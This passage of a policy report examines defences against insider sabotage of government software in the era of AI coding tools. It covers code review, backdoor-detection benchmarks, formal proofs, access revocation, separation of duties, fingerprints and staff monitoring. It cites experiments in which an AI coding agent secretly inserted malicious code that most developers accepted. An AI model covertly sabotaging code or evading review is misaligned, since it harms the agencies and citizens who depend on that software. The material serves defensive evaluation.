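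Reviewers find flaws more easily when they know that something is wrong. In a later online experiment, some developers missed a well-known type of flaw, so researchers told them it was there and asked them to look again. Many then found it, but 60 participants still could not.

The closest test of deliberate sabotage is *Coding With "Enemy"* (2026), in which more than 100 developers each spent about five hours on a programming task with an AI agent that was secretly trying to insert malicious code. Of these developers, 94% failed to detect it. According to RDEL's *How well can developers detect sabotage from an AI coding agent?*, a newsletter summary of the study, 86% reported a security-related background and 70% had more than three years' coding experience. Without a monitoring tool, developers accepted the malicious code in 83 of 88 sessions. The researchers attributed this partly to developers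 reviewing very little of the code and trusting the agent too much.

With 88 sessions, the 94% has a margin of error of about five points, so the rate is clearly high for this task. It is less clear how well it applies to people reviewing a colleague's code. The developers were supervising their own tool while trying to finish a job. A reviewer who only has to examine the change might look harder, but might also trust a colleague of ten years more than any AI agent.

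In one version of the experiment, a separate AI monitor warned developers about suspicious code. Sabotage succeeded less often, but 56% of the developers still accepted the code. This group had at most about 19 people, so the true rate could easily be 20 percentage points higher or lower. The result still suggests that detecting suspicious code isn't enough, because someone also has to believe the warning.

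There are hardly any detection rates from real projects, partly for ethical reasons. In 2021 it emerged that researchers at the University of Minnesota had sent deliberately flawed changes to the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, without their consent. The maintainers objected to being experimented on, barred the university from contributing and re-reviewed its earlier changes. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper.

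An employer can openly test whether its reviewers find planted code. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal for AI companies to check whether their oversight would catch an AI system told to sabotage their research. A public body could test its reviewers in the same way, with their general consent, on a copy of the system that never goes live. It could then measure its own detection rate instead of relying on one from students and volunteers.

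### Automated review of source code

AI systems have done better than people in some tests, though they were tested on different flaws. DARPA, the US defence research agency, reports the results of a contest it ran in *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Seven teams' AI systems searched 54 million lines of real software in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. Together the systems found 54 of them (86%), up from 37% at the semi-final a year earlier, and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. The average cost was about $152 per task.

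The 86% is the combined score of all seven systems, so an agency that ran only one should expect to find fewer flaws. The contest covered security weaknesses in general and did not test whether the systems could recognise a function written to do harm.

An ordinary product, GitHub Copilot's review feature, did much worse in the same year. Amro and Alalfi (2025), in *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, gave it code with known security flaws. It often missed serious ones and commented mainly on style and typing errors. Specialist teams built the contest systems over two years, so the gap is not surprising, but a busy agency is more likely to switch on a built-in feature than to install a research system.

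Both results are more than a year old, and the models have improved quickly. In the experiments behind *Can AI find and repair insecure code?*, detection and repair rates rose from roughly 50% in October 2024 to 75–80% in September 2025. By October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described bugs as something AI "can now easily find". The 2025 rates are therefore unlikely to be the best that AI reviewers can do today.

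Some automated checks do not use AI. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) presents a tool that runs the old and new versions of a program on many automatically generated inputs and raises an alarm if the new version does something both new and unusual. In ten-minute runs, the tool caught on average 90% of backdoored changes and 83% of backdoored releases, and wrongly flagged 0.2% of safe changes and 4.3% of safe releases. The 90% figure is rough because the test included only 13 backdoored changes, all in open-source projects. Nobody has published a similar test on a benefits or payroll system.

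The false alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate because planted code is rare. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 changes a year and one of them is sabotage. A tool that wrongly flags 0.2% of safe changes would raise about 20 false alarms a year. Staff could investigate all of them, especially since Kokkonis and colleagues report that their tool narrows each alarm to fewer than a dozen lines. A tool with a false alarm rate of 28% would raise about 2,800, and staff would soon stop reading them.

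### Checking the finished program

An agency that buys software often gets the finished program without its source code. Even an agency that has the source code may not know whether the running program was built from it, as with Tipton's machines in Wisconsin.

Compiled programs are harder to examine than source code because compiling removes much of what makes the code readable, such as the names programmers give to its parts. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) explains that an examiner has to reconstruct what the program does before analyzing it.

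Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026), in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, put backdoors into several open-source network programs and gave AI agents only the compiled versions. The best model found 49% of the backdoors, although a skilled human specialist could have spotted them fairly easily. In 28% of tests on clean programs, models reported problems that did not exist. The researchers concluded that the method was not ready for practical use and said they would want a false alarm rate below 0.001%. That target is sensible for scanning all the software in the world, but an agency checking a few hundred releases a year could accept a much higher rate.

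Quesma's results page, *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, shows how much models differ. One version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex found 46% of the backdoors with no false alarms, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49% but wrongly flagged 17% of clean programs. The Codex version would be the better choice for most agencies. But the benchmark has only 33 tasks. Even if all 33 had been clean programs, zero false alarms would be consistent with an actual rate of up to about 9%.

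| Test | Reviewer | Material | Planted code or flaws found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coding With "Enemy"*, no monitor | Developers | Their AI agent's code | About 6% | Not reported |
| DARPA | Seven AI systems combined | Source code | 86% | Not reported |
| Kokkonis and colleagues | Automated tool without AI | Single changes | 90% | 0.2% |
| Kokkonis and colleagues | Automated tool without AI | Whole releases | 83% | 4.3% |
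| Quesma | GPT-5.2 Codex | Finished programs | 46% | 0% |
| Quesma | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Finished programs | 49% | 17% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because each test used different flaws, some much easier to find than others. The developers in the first row were also the only reviewers who did not know they were supposed to look for something.

The models in the last two rows predate the summer of 2026. The best score on the benchmark had more than doubled in about a year, from 21% for a model released in March 2025, so today's models may well find more.

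### More code than people can read

AI has also increased the amount of code to review. In 2026, one engineer supervising Claude translated about 535,000 lines of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into Rust in 11 days, according to Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). Engineer's Codex reported in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026) that GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, with one engineer doing most of the work. The new version has more than 800,000 lines.

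A careful reviewer who reads 300 lines an hour for six hours a day (an assumed rate) would need about 297 working days to read 535,000 lines. Keeping up with an 11-day rewrite of that length would take 27 such reviewers. In practice, teams check a rewrite mostly by testing whether the new program behaves like the old one, which works only for the cases somebody thought to test. This matters to public bodies because vendors now offer to replace their old programs wholesale.

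Everyday changes are smaller, but together they amount to a lot of code. Bodkin and colleagues studied open-source AI projects from 224 organisations, covering between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted changes per quarter. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Over the same period, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the earlier rate on changes with no detected AI use, and to 36% on changes with detected AI use.

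With 2.83 times as much code and 0.36 to 0.46 times as many comments per line, each contributor's work attracted between 1.0 and 1.3 times as many comments as before. This estimate is rough because it combines a median with overall rates. Reviewers seem to have made about the same number of comments on nearly three times as much code, as one would expect if their attention were fixed.

Comments are an imperfect measure of reviewers' attention. Automated tools may now catch small errors that people used to point out, and AI-written code may be wordier, giving reviewers less to say about each line. Bodkin and colleagues did not measure how long reviewers spent reading. They also studied AI projects, whose developers probably adopted AI tools earlier than a benefits agency would.

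The share of changes that a person formally reviewed fell much less than the comments did. It stayed at about 80% for changes without detected AI use and was typically eight percentage points lower for changes with it. That gap disappeared when the researchers counted each contributor equally. The exception was 42 accounts that used automation to submit very large numbers of changes, for which the share dropped below 30%. An agency that checks only whether somebody approved each change could therefore see a high review rate even as reviews became less thorough.

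*Can AI find and repair insecure code?* reports that AI-written code is about as likely to contain security weaknesses as code that developers write themselves. But if the amount of code nearly triples and flaws per line stay the same, the number of flaws nearly triples too. Reviewers then have more accidental flaws to deal with, and any one flaw they find is even less likely to be deliberate.

Security also depends more on review than it used to. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) found that professional software engineers who use AI assistants tend to think about security when they review code, whereas they used to think about it while writing. As in the 2013 experiment, years of experience did not reliably predict how well people did.

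Bodkin and colleagues propose that AI companies hold "comprehension audits". Independent auditors would pick a piece of work at short notice and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they could not, its release would stop until they could. If staff do not understand a quarter of the pieces of work they are responsible for, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one of those pieces.

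Such audits would suit an agency worried that its staff approve code they have not understood. They are much weaker against a single act of sabotage, because someone who planted a function understands it, and auditing 17 of 10,000 changes at random has less than a 0.2% chance of selecting the sabotaged one.

### Does AI help the reviewer as much as the author?

Insiders and reviewers can use the same models, but they don't gain equally. Insiders who can already program mainly save time. Reviewers often face code from a part of the system they hardly know, and an assistant can help them understand it. An AI reviewer can also read every change in full, which no person can do at the volumes just described.

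Reviewers also gain an advantage over time, because a planted function has to get past today's checks and every later one. An agency could now have a new model examine its whole system each year. If each search had an independent 50% chance of finding a particular function, three searches would find it seven times out of eight. But a later model may well miss what an earlier one missed, so the real gain would be smaller.

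An insider who plants code needs to succeed only once, while the reviewer has to be right about thousands of changes and loses time to every false alarm. An agency also has to buy a review tool, connect it to old systems and give somebody time to follow up its warnings, whereas an insider who has an assistant can start right away.

On the published evidence, AI can probably help reviewers at least as much as it helps experienced programmers who turn to sabotage. For insiders who could not have written the code themselves, the assistant makes the attempt possible, and better review can only reduce the chance that it works. In both cases, review tools help the agencies that use them and act on their findings. The developers who accepted malicious code despite a warning did so even though the tool had correctly detected it.

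### What a mathematical proof can guarantee

Formal verification can check code without a person reading all of it, by using a machine-checked proof that the code has a stated property. Someone first writes the property in a precise mathematical language. A person or an AI then writes a proof that the code has this property for every input the property covers, and a small program checks every step. Unlike a test, which shows only that the program handled the tested inputs correctly, a proof can cover inputs that nobody thought to try.

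An AI can safely write the proof even if it sometimes makes things up, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and makes the AI try again (Kleppmann 2025, *Prediction*). People have to trust the checker, which is small, but not the AI or the proof.

Until recently, formal verification took too much work for almost everyone. *CSLib* (2026) gives the example of seL4, the first formally verified operating system kernel, whose verification required more than 20 person-years and about 480,000 lines of specification and proof. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), about 375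 times the total for seL4. No team could read that much, but nobody has to, because a program can check the proofs.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 specified entry points to the libraries, for inputs smaller than 64 megabytes. Within those limits, the program will finish normally, without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its own internal checks. The proofs apply to the compiled code, so these guarantees don't depend on trusting the step from source code to finished program. But the proofs assume a mathematical model of a computer running Linux on a RISC-V chip, and they hold in practice only as far as a real machine matches that model.

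The blockchain company Category Labs reports that formal verification of critical parts of its software exposed bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed in review. The company is describing its own work, but the result is plausible because code that violates a property cannot be proved to satisfy it.

None of this shows that a program does what its owner wants. A pension system could be proven never to crash and still pay people the wrong amounts if the proof doesn't cover the amounts. To rule out hidden functionality, an agency would have to specify what the program should do in every case, then prove that it does this and nothing more. For a benefits system, that would mean expressing legislation, decades of amendments and many unwritten office rules in mathematical form.

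Kleppmann expects that as proofs get cheaper, the hard part will be stating the right property to prove. An agency could start with a few narrow but important rules, such as that every payment must match an approved claim. That rule is short enough for a benefits specialist who cannot program to check. The agency would need to protect the rules as carefully as the code, have someone other than the programmer approve any change to the rules, and repeat the proof for every new version of the program.

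## Controls on access and software changes

Code review depends on somebody understanding the code, and a formal proof depends on somebody choosing the right property to prove. An agency can also limit what any one person can do to a system, or check independently whether the system or its results have changed. Most of these limits and checks work the same way whether an expert, a novice or an AI wrote the code.

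### Closing accounts when people leave

When an employee or contractor leaves, the personnel office or the supplier has to tell the system administrators. The administrators list everything that gives the person access, including named accounts, remote connections, shared passwords and building passes. They revoke all of this access at the same time, ideally when the person learns of the dismissal. They then compare the active accounts with the current staff list to catch any they missed.

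The Akhter brothers' employer closed one account and left the other open, and about a quarter of the saboteurs in the 2005 study still had access that nobody had switched off. Closing an account is just as useful when the person has an AI coding assistant, but delay is more dangerous because an agent lets them do more in their last hour of access. Administrators now also have to list any agents the person set up, since an agent with its own login could keep running after its owner leaves.

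Recent audits suggest that US agencies often close accounts late. In June 2025, about 17,000 of the nearly 21,500 IRS employees on administrative leave could still get into its network, and over 14,000 could still use at least one sensitive system. They had accepted an offer to resign and did not need the access for work. MeriTalk reports a smaller check of 52people who left the IRS between February and July 2025 and had used their own devices for work. The IRS had failed to remove access from those devices for 23 of them (44%). The tax inspector general raised the problem on 1 October, at least two months after the last of them left, and the IRS fixed it the next day. According to evidence the IRS provided, none of the 23 had used the access.

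The number of departures in 2025 made revoking former employees' access harder than usual. Nearly 378,000 federal employees left that year, according to GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026). If agencies had failed to revoke all access for only 1% of them, almost 3,800 former employees would have kept some. That figure excludes contractors, who carried out several of the attacks described earlier.

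### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving each account only the rights its holder's job requires. An agency defines what rights each role needs and grants only those. When a particular task requires stronger rights, the agency grants them and withdraws them when the task ends. It also reviews everyone's rights periodically, because people who change jobs tend to accumulate them.

The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that all of the more than 76,000 network users at US Customs and Border Protection had access to one highly privileged account, FedScoop reported. Any of them could use it to change passwords, permissions and security settings. If 500 of them needed such rights (an invented figure), about 150 times as many people as necessary had the access to do serious damage.

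AI coding assistants should make the most difference to people whose access exceeds their programming skill. An agency enlarges this group when it grants unnecessary access rights, and revoking those rights takes people out of it, however good the assistants become.

Payment systems have had similar problems. GAO examined the access that two members of DOGE, the Trump administration's efficiency team, had to Treasury payment systems in early 2025. One had access to three of the systems that pay out tax refunds, benefits and salaries, according to FedScoop. The two broke several IT security rules, and the Treasury fell short on its controls. GAO was checking compliance with the rules, and it did not report any sabotage, but corrupting these systems would harm many people.

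### A second approver

Least privilege still leaves some people with dangerous rights. Under separation of duties, when one person requests a release or a mass deletion, the system holds the request until a different authorised person approves it. The system has to enforce this, because a written rule does not stop someone willing to break it. For deletions, an agency can add a waiting period during which anyone responsible for the data can cancel the request.

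A second approver is probably more effective against mass deletion than against planted code. The experiments showed that reviewers often miss flaws in code, but an approver can easily understand and refuse a request to delete 96 government databases, and AI does not make such a request look more reasonable.

Most of the evidence for separation of duties comes from cases where it was missing. Costa lists weak separation among the failings that insiders exploited, including designs that left no one to "check the checker". Harris and Tipton both held jobs in which no one checked the checker. Cases where a second person refused to approve a change are much less likely to reach a court or a researcher.

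Staffing is the main difficulty with these controls. The IRS has lost 42% of its IT workforce, according to FedScoop's *IRS IT department has shrunk 42% under Trump*. The agency moved 13% to another office, and the other 29% left. A team of six that lost the same share would have three or four people. They would still have to cover holidays and night-time emergencies, and each would approve a larger share of the others' work. An agency can bring in approvers from another team, but they will know the system less well.

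### Tracing each change to a person and a request

To sign a change, a developer uses a secret key, a long number that only they hold. Software combines the key with the text of the change to produce a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the secret key signed exactly this text, and the check fails if even one character is later altered. The agency then links each signed change to an approved request, which records who asked for the work and why. An automated check at release can reject any change that lacks a valid signature or a matching request.

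In one of Costa's cases, a project leader was able to sabotage the team's work because the organisation could not tie actions to a single user. Signatures would have helped there. However, a signature identifies a key, and an insider with permission to make changes has a valid one. Jia Tan signed releases of XZ Utils, but the signatures did not help users because nobody had established who Jia Tan was.

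A signature on AI-written code still shows which developer's key was used to submit it. This fits the British rule that developers are as responsible for an assistant's code as for their own. The link between the code and a developer weakens if agents submit changes through a shared account. An agency can avoid this by giving each agent its own key and naming a person responsible for that agent.

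SLSA (2025) is an open standard for protecting software from tampering. Its earlier versions dealt mainly with how suppliers build programs from source code, but version 1.2, released in November 2025, covers how an organisation manages the source code itself. SLSA's *Source* sets four levels for this.

| Level | Requirement | Use against an insider |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the code in a version control system | Staff can compare one version with another |
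| 2 | Preserve the full history and record how each version came about | Investigators can see who changed what, and when |
| 3 | Enforce the organisation's own rules by technical means | Buyers get evidence that the rules applied to each version |
| 4 | Have two trusted people agree to every change | No one can alter protected code alone |

Only level 4 requires two people for a change, and an agent does not count as one of them. If a developer submits code that an agent wrote, a colleague has to approve it. If the agent submits the code under its own name, two people have to review it. However, an organisation may permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from this rule. SLSA's examples are programs with narrow jobs, such as moving code between projects. The definition requires that no single person can influence the robot's identity or its own code, but it does not mention the instructions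 people give the robot, which largely determine what a coding agent writes. An agency adopting the standard should probably not extend the exemption to coding agents.

The SLSA levels also apply only from the day an organisation adopts them, not to earlier versions. For a benefits program that people have been changing since the 1980s, a level 4 rating would cover only a small part of the code.

### File fingerprints and the Philippine election server

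A file fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a computer calculates from a file's contents. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. An agency calculates the fingerprint of the approved program, stores it somewhere safe, and later compares it with the fingerprint of the program that is running. If the two match, the files are almost certainly identical. A mismatch shows that something has changed, but not what or why.

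Before the Philippine election of 9 May 2016, the Commission on Elections (Comelec) published one fingerprint for the software on every vote-counting machine in the country. The machines printed their fingerprint on start-up reports and election returns, so any voter could check it against the published one, according to VERA Files' *Just 1 hash code for all vote-counting machines* (2016). The fingerprint consisted of 32 pairs of letters and digits, which allows 2<sup>256</sup> possible values, so two different programs are extremely unlikely to share one by accident.

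The trouble that night was on a different computer, the "transparency server", which sent unofficial results to the media, political parties and watchdog groups. Names containing "ñ" were appearing with a question mark. Marlon Garcia of Smartmatic, which supplied the voting technology, corrected the script that produced the results files. Rappler explains that each batch of results went out with fingerprints for recipients to check it against, but that staff forgot to generate a new fingerprint after the correction. From about 7.30 p.m. until 8 the next morning, observers who ran the check got a mismatch.

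The check worked as designed. An IT consultant monitoring the count said his group found the mismatch during routine verification, tested more files, and went to the server room for an explanation (*Comelec server tweaked but fraud unproven, IT expert claims* (2016)). He said they had no evidence of cheating. Ferdinand Marcos Jr., who had just lost his early lead in the vice-presidential race to Leni Robredo, alleged that somebody had rigged the results.

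It is less clear that the mismatch exposed the change. Rappler and The Philippine Star's *Smartmatic cleared in server script alteration* (2016) report that staff announced the correction beforehand and that no party objected. But according to *No poll fraud–Comelec*, Comelec acknowledged that the parties heard about it only after Garcia had made it. On either account, this was an open correction that staff handled badly. The watchdog group Namfrel agreed that the correction did not affect the results and blamed last-minute changes and poor quality control (*Namfrel* (2016)). VERA Files' *Comelec denies cheating in hash code change* reports that Comelec officials also said the fingerprints of the counting machines and the official canvassing system had not changed.

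The server also had a form of separation of duties. Comelec and Smartmatic each held half of its password, so neither could change the server alone. Staff from both took part in the correction, but Comelec's commissioners did not know about it. The commission's fact-finding team concluded that nobody had broken protocol because no protocol existed, and recommended clearer rules and better training for the IT staff. But in 2017 the Justice Department ordered charges against six employees of Comelec and Smartmatic, Rappler reported, on the grounds that the Comelec staff in the room had no authority to permit the change and that the offence did not require criminal intent. The order was not a finding of guilt, but the dispute shows that people who hold part of a password also need clear authority to approve changes.

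Rappler's technical experts thought nobody would have noticed if Smartmatic had promptly issued a new fingerprint with the corrected files. So a fingerprint gives little independent assurance when the organisation that changes the file also supplies the fingerprint to check it against. Someone else should hold the approved fingerprint, and ideally do the comparison with their own equipment.

Wisconsin's lottery machines ran different software from the version that outsiders had checked. Comparing the two would probably have revealed the difference years earlier, provided that somebody outside Tipton's organisation had done it. This is a judgement in hindsight, but the comparison takes minutes and requires no understanding of the code.

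### Rebuilding the program independently

A fingerprint can show that the running program is the one the agency approved, but not that the approved program came from the source code that reviewers read. A reproducible build makes it possible to check this. The developers hold constant everything that could vary between builds, such as tool versions and any dates the tools insert. Two or more independent teams then build the program from the same source code and compare fingerprints. If someone has added something to the program on one team's build system, that team's fingerprint will differ.

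Volunteers have made most of Debian, a widely used version of Linux, reproducible, so the method works on a large scale. There is less evidence that it catches saboteurs, and none of the prosecutions described earlier depended on it. It also cannot reveal a hidden function that is already in the source code, since every team would build the same flawed program.

AI-written code does not weaken the comparison of builds as long as the agency treats the AI's output as source code and stores it before the build. If an AI tool generates code during the build, two builds may differ even if no one has tampered with them, because a model often produces different code from the same request. The comparison would then raise too many false alarms to be useful.

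Most of the cost of independently rebuilding software comes from adapting old build systems and paying a second team. Publishing the source code lets outsiders do some of the work. NHS England closed some of its public code repositories, but new British government guidance has since reaffirmed that public bodies should publish their code by default (OpenSSF, *Open by Default After AI*, 2026). An agency that has to keep its code private can still ask a second department or an auditor to rebuild the software.

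### Backups that one administrator cannot delete

Backups limit the harm from the destruction of data and programs. The agency copies both on a schedule and gives control of the copies to people who do not administer the live system. It can also lock each copy so that nobody, not even an administrator, can alter or delete it for a set period. It then practises restoring the copies, because an untested backup may not work.

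Costa describes an insider who deleted the only copy of a live system's source code. The organisation could not recover the code because nobody had enforced its backup procedures. In other cases, poor backups made mass deletions of data more damaging.

An agency that backs up its data once a day can still lose up to 24 hours of work. Restoring the data also takes time. If each of 96 databases needed two hours and a single team restored them one after another around the clock, the last would return after eight days. Backups help less when sabotage goes unnoticed for a long time, because the copies contain the same hidden function or corrupted records. An agency that keeps old versions for years can at least compare them to find out when the change appeared.

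None of this depends on the saboteur's skill, so AI makes little difference to it. Good backups also protect against an AI agent that deletes something by mistake, which gives agencies another reason to pay for them.

### Checking results instead of code

An agency can also check the software's output without examining the software itself. In an election, for example, if voters mark paper ballots and a machine counts them, auditors can compare the machine's record with the paper. Election researchers call such a system software-independent, meaning that an undetected fault in the software cannot cause an undetectable error in the outcome.

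The audit can be small because the number of ballots it needs hardly depends on how many people voted. Suppose a machine reports that one of two candidates won by two percentage points. Each switched vote changes the margin by two votes, so if the reported winner actually lost, the machine must have misrecorded at least 1% of the ballots. Auditors pick 300 ballots at random and compare each with the machine's record. If 1% of the ballots are wrong, the chance of finding at least one error is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%, and an error would lead to a larger check. A narrower margin requires a larger sample, and for a lead of 0.2 points, auditors would need about 3,000 ballots.

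Paper ballots also settled the Philippine dispute. They were the only convincing way to resolve the doubts about the software that arose from its fingerprints. Marcos challenged the result, and the Supreme Court, sitting as the electoral tribunal, ordered a hand recount of ballots from three provinces he chose. Robredo's lead grew slightly, and the court dismissed the challenge in 2021.

Lotteries have no paper record of what the numbers should have been, so they rely on statistics. A simple test is to check whether each number comes up about as often as it should. But in a game that draws six numbers from 49, it would take nearly 1,500 draws, or about 14 years at two draws a week, to have an 80% chance of showing that one particular number came up 20% too often.

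Looking at the winners is quicker. Someone who buys ten tickets a week for six years has about a 1 in 4,500 chance of winning that game's jackpot once, and about a 1 in 40 million chance of winning it twice. Even among a million such players, a double winner would be unlikely. Tipton's circle held seven known winning tickets over about six years. The wins were in several states and under different names, so lotteries would have had to share records and find out who was behind each claim to notice the pattern.

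A benefits agency can borrow from both methods. Staff can recalculate 300 randomly chosen payments from the case files, which gives a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects 1% of payments. Rarer faults need larger samples. The agency can also have a separate team write a second program that recalculates every payment, and investigate any differences. AI coding tools should make the second program much cheaper to write. The two programs might share mistakes if the same model wrote both, and the check would lose most of its value against insiders if the same people could change both.

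Costa found that insiders could feel safe from detection in organisations that had not planned automatic checks on their data. Such checks may therefore deter some insiders as well as catch others.

### What the rules require

The main American guidance is NIST's Secure Software Development Framework. The latest revision, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), is a draft released for comment in December 2025. In May 2026, NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* page still listed version 1.1 as final.

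The draft recommends most of the controls on software changes described here. It suggests that organisations restrict access to code, trace every change to an individual account, sign changes, publish fingerprints for releases and set up reproducible builds. It also recommends continually improving security processes and making updates reliable. To make updates reliable, suppliers would release new versions in stages and let customers return to the last working version. These measures would also limit the harm from a sabotaged release.

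Booth and colleagues stress, however, that none of these examples is compulsory and that organisations can pick the ones that suit their risks. One example has the owner of the code approve all changes made by others, but does not cover the owner's own changes. The owner can be a whole team, so an agency could add its own rule requiring a second member's approval, whereas SLSA's level 4 already applies to everyone.

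Until January 2026, suppliers had to sign a standard form attesting to their security practices before federal agencies could use certain outside software (Inside Government Contracts, *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement*, 2026). Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, ended that requirement. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), he called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it put compliance ahead of real security. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware and set security policies that match their risks. They can choose whether to keep using the form and whether to require suppliers to list a program's components.

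Protection against insiders has probably weakened only modestly. Suppliers filled in the form themselves, and a company's signed statement that it controls access to its code is weak evidence that it does. But the form set the same minimum for every agency to request. Each agency now has to decide what to require, and those with the fewest security staff are likely to require the least.

### Are established controls enough?

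Some security specialists think that familiar controls can handle most of the new risk from AI. Johnson (2026) interviewed several of them for *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into systems. Matt Hartman, a former official at the US cybersecurity agency, said companies could restrict agents' permissions, monitor them and build in stronger safeguards, with some loss of speed and capability. The specialists were talking about AI agents, but the argument is stronger for human insiders, because closed accounts, protected backups and paper ballots work just as well whether or not the insider has an AI coding assistant.

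Approval of code changes is the main exception, because it relies on people understanding far more code than they used to have to read.

The stronger objection is that many agencies apply these controls inconsistently. Suppose three independent controls would each stop 70% of sabotage attempts. An agency with all three would let through 2.7% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If each control were in place only half the time, at random, 27% would get through. If half of all agencies had all three controls and the other half had none, the figure would be 51%. The numbers are invented, but they show that patchy use can matter far more than improving any single control. In practice, gaps probably do cluster in the same agencies, because an agency too short of staff to close old accounts is also likely to struggle to separate duties.

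The audits cannot show how common such gaps are across government, because inspectors general tend to look where they expect problems and the press reports the worst findings. Some agencies do well. The General Services Administration's security audit for 2025 produced only one recommendation, which concerned a single system (GSA Office of Inspector General's *Independent Auditors' FISMA Audit Report*). That suggests a large public body can implement the controls, at least if it has a stable budget and enough staff.

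The controls also differ greatly in the time and money they require. Closing an account or comparing a fingerprint takes minutes, and the IRS removed the 23 people's access within a day of somebody pointing it out. Separating duties in a team of three, or making a 40-year-old payroll program reproducible, could take years and money that the agency may not have.

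## Monitoring staff and their use of AI tools

Even an agency that closes old accounts promptly and requires a second approver has to trust some people with enough access to do damage. User activity monitoring means recording and analysing what staff do on an organisation's systems to detect when someone starts to abuse their access, ideally before the public is harmed.

### From a log entry to a human decision

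Monitoring software on a network can record logins, web browsing, email, printing and access to shared files. Software on each computer can record actions that never cross the network, such as copying a file to a removable drive. *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021), Carnegie Mellon's main guide for employers, lists 25 technical sources of data, including file access logs, changes to people's permissions and help-desk tickets. It also lists 15 other sources, including door passes, disciplinary records and company credit card statements.

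A central system combines the records, because two events that look harmless separately may look odd together. If an account is in use at an office desk while door records show that its owner is not in the building, somebody else is probably using it.

The software identifies odd behaviour by comparing it with a baseline, a statistical picture of normal behaviour. The baseline can come from a person's own past or from colleagues in similar jobs. Either can mislead, because a comparison with the past will flag someone who has just been promoted, and a comparison with colleagues will flag the only person in a team who does a particular task.

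Google's system, Facade, compares people with those they work with. Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Facade*, explain that it learns from ordinary activity which employees tend to open which documents, database tables and internal sites. A person's "context" is mainly their job type, length of service and closest colleagues. In effect, Facade ranks each event by this ratio:

P(action given the person's context) ÷ P(action)

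Suppose 0.1% of all events at a company involve a certain payroll table, but 5% of events among payroll staff do. For a payroll clerk, the ratio of the team's share to the company's share is 50. For someone in a team where the share is 0.001%, the ratio is 0.01, and the event ranks among the most suspicious. A rare action is therefore suspicious only if it is rare for that kind of employee.

An analyst opens the highest-ranked cases and looks for an innocent explanation, such as a new project or covering for a colleague on holiday. If the analyst finds none, they normally pass the case to a small team that includes personnel and legal staff. The team decides whether to look further, speak to the person or suspend their access.

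### Tests in real organisations

To test Facade, 15 Google employees spent two weeks playing malicious insiders under supervision. They looked for sensitive information outside their normal work, and the researchers tried to find them among more than 100,000 employees. If analysts had examined the ten people Facade ranked most suspicious each day, they would have found three or four of the 15. That is 140 examinations over 14 days, of which roughly one in 40 would have caught an attacker. This generously assumes that analysts recognise every attacker they examine.

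Kantchelian and colleagues also report that in its first weeks of live use, Facade uncovered several real malicious events that nobody had suspected. But the volunteers were looking for information and did not damage anything. The researchers also say that Facade cannot detect malicious acts that look like a person's everyday work. A developer who maintains a pension program changes its code every day, so this kind of monitoring would do little to reveal a hidden function that the developer planted. An agency has to rely on review and independent checks instead.

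An older American project, PRODIGAL, used 16 months of real activity from about 5,500 people at an unnamed organisation. A separate team inserted 54 simulated cases of insider misconduct without telling the researchers what they were. *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* (Goldberg, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that a combination of many detectors ranked a day of misconduct above an ordinary day 75% to 93% of the time, depending on the month. Random ranking would do so 50% of the time.

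Even at 93%, an analyst would still have a lot to read. A month contained about 150,000 person-days of activity, so a day of misconduct that outranked 93% of the others would have about 10,500 ordinary days above it. The system was useful because a few of the inserted days ranked much higher than that. In October 2012, an analyst using the best detector would have reached one group of conspirators after reviewing 17 person-days of activity and another after 13, but nobody could have known in advance which detector would be best that month.

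PRODIGAL also had a detector designed specifically for saboteurs. It did worse than the combined system in all seven cases where Goldberg and colleagues compared them, and in two it did no better than chance. Seven cases is a small sample, but the results suggest that a profile of the typical saboteur is a poor basis for monitoring.

The researchers could not measure PRODIGAL's actual false alarm rate, because nobody knew whether any of the 5,500 real people were also misbehaving. Any organisation that tests a detector on its own staff has this problem.

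For public bodies, the closest thing to an evaluation is an audit of the US tax agency, the IRS, by its inspector general, TIGTA. The audit dealt more with coverage than with accuracy. FedScoop's *Treasury watchdog calls on IRS to step up insider threat monitoring* reports that information was missing for 67% of the systems on a key audit list. TIGTA's *Improvements Are Needed for an Effective User Behavior Analytics Capability* (2022) recommended that the monitoring team keep an up-to-date inventory of all systems and record feedback on the incidents it referred to others. Without that feedback, an agency cannot tell how many of its alerts were correct.

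### Results on artificial data

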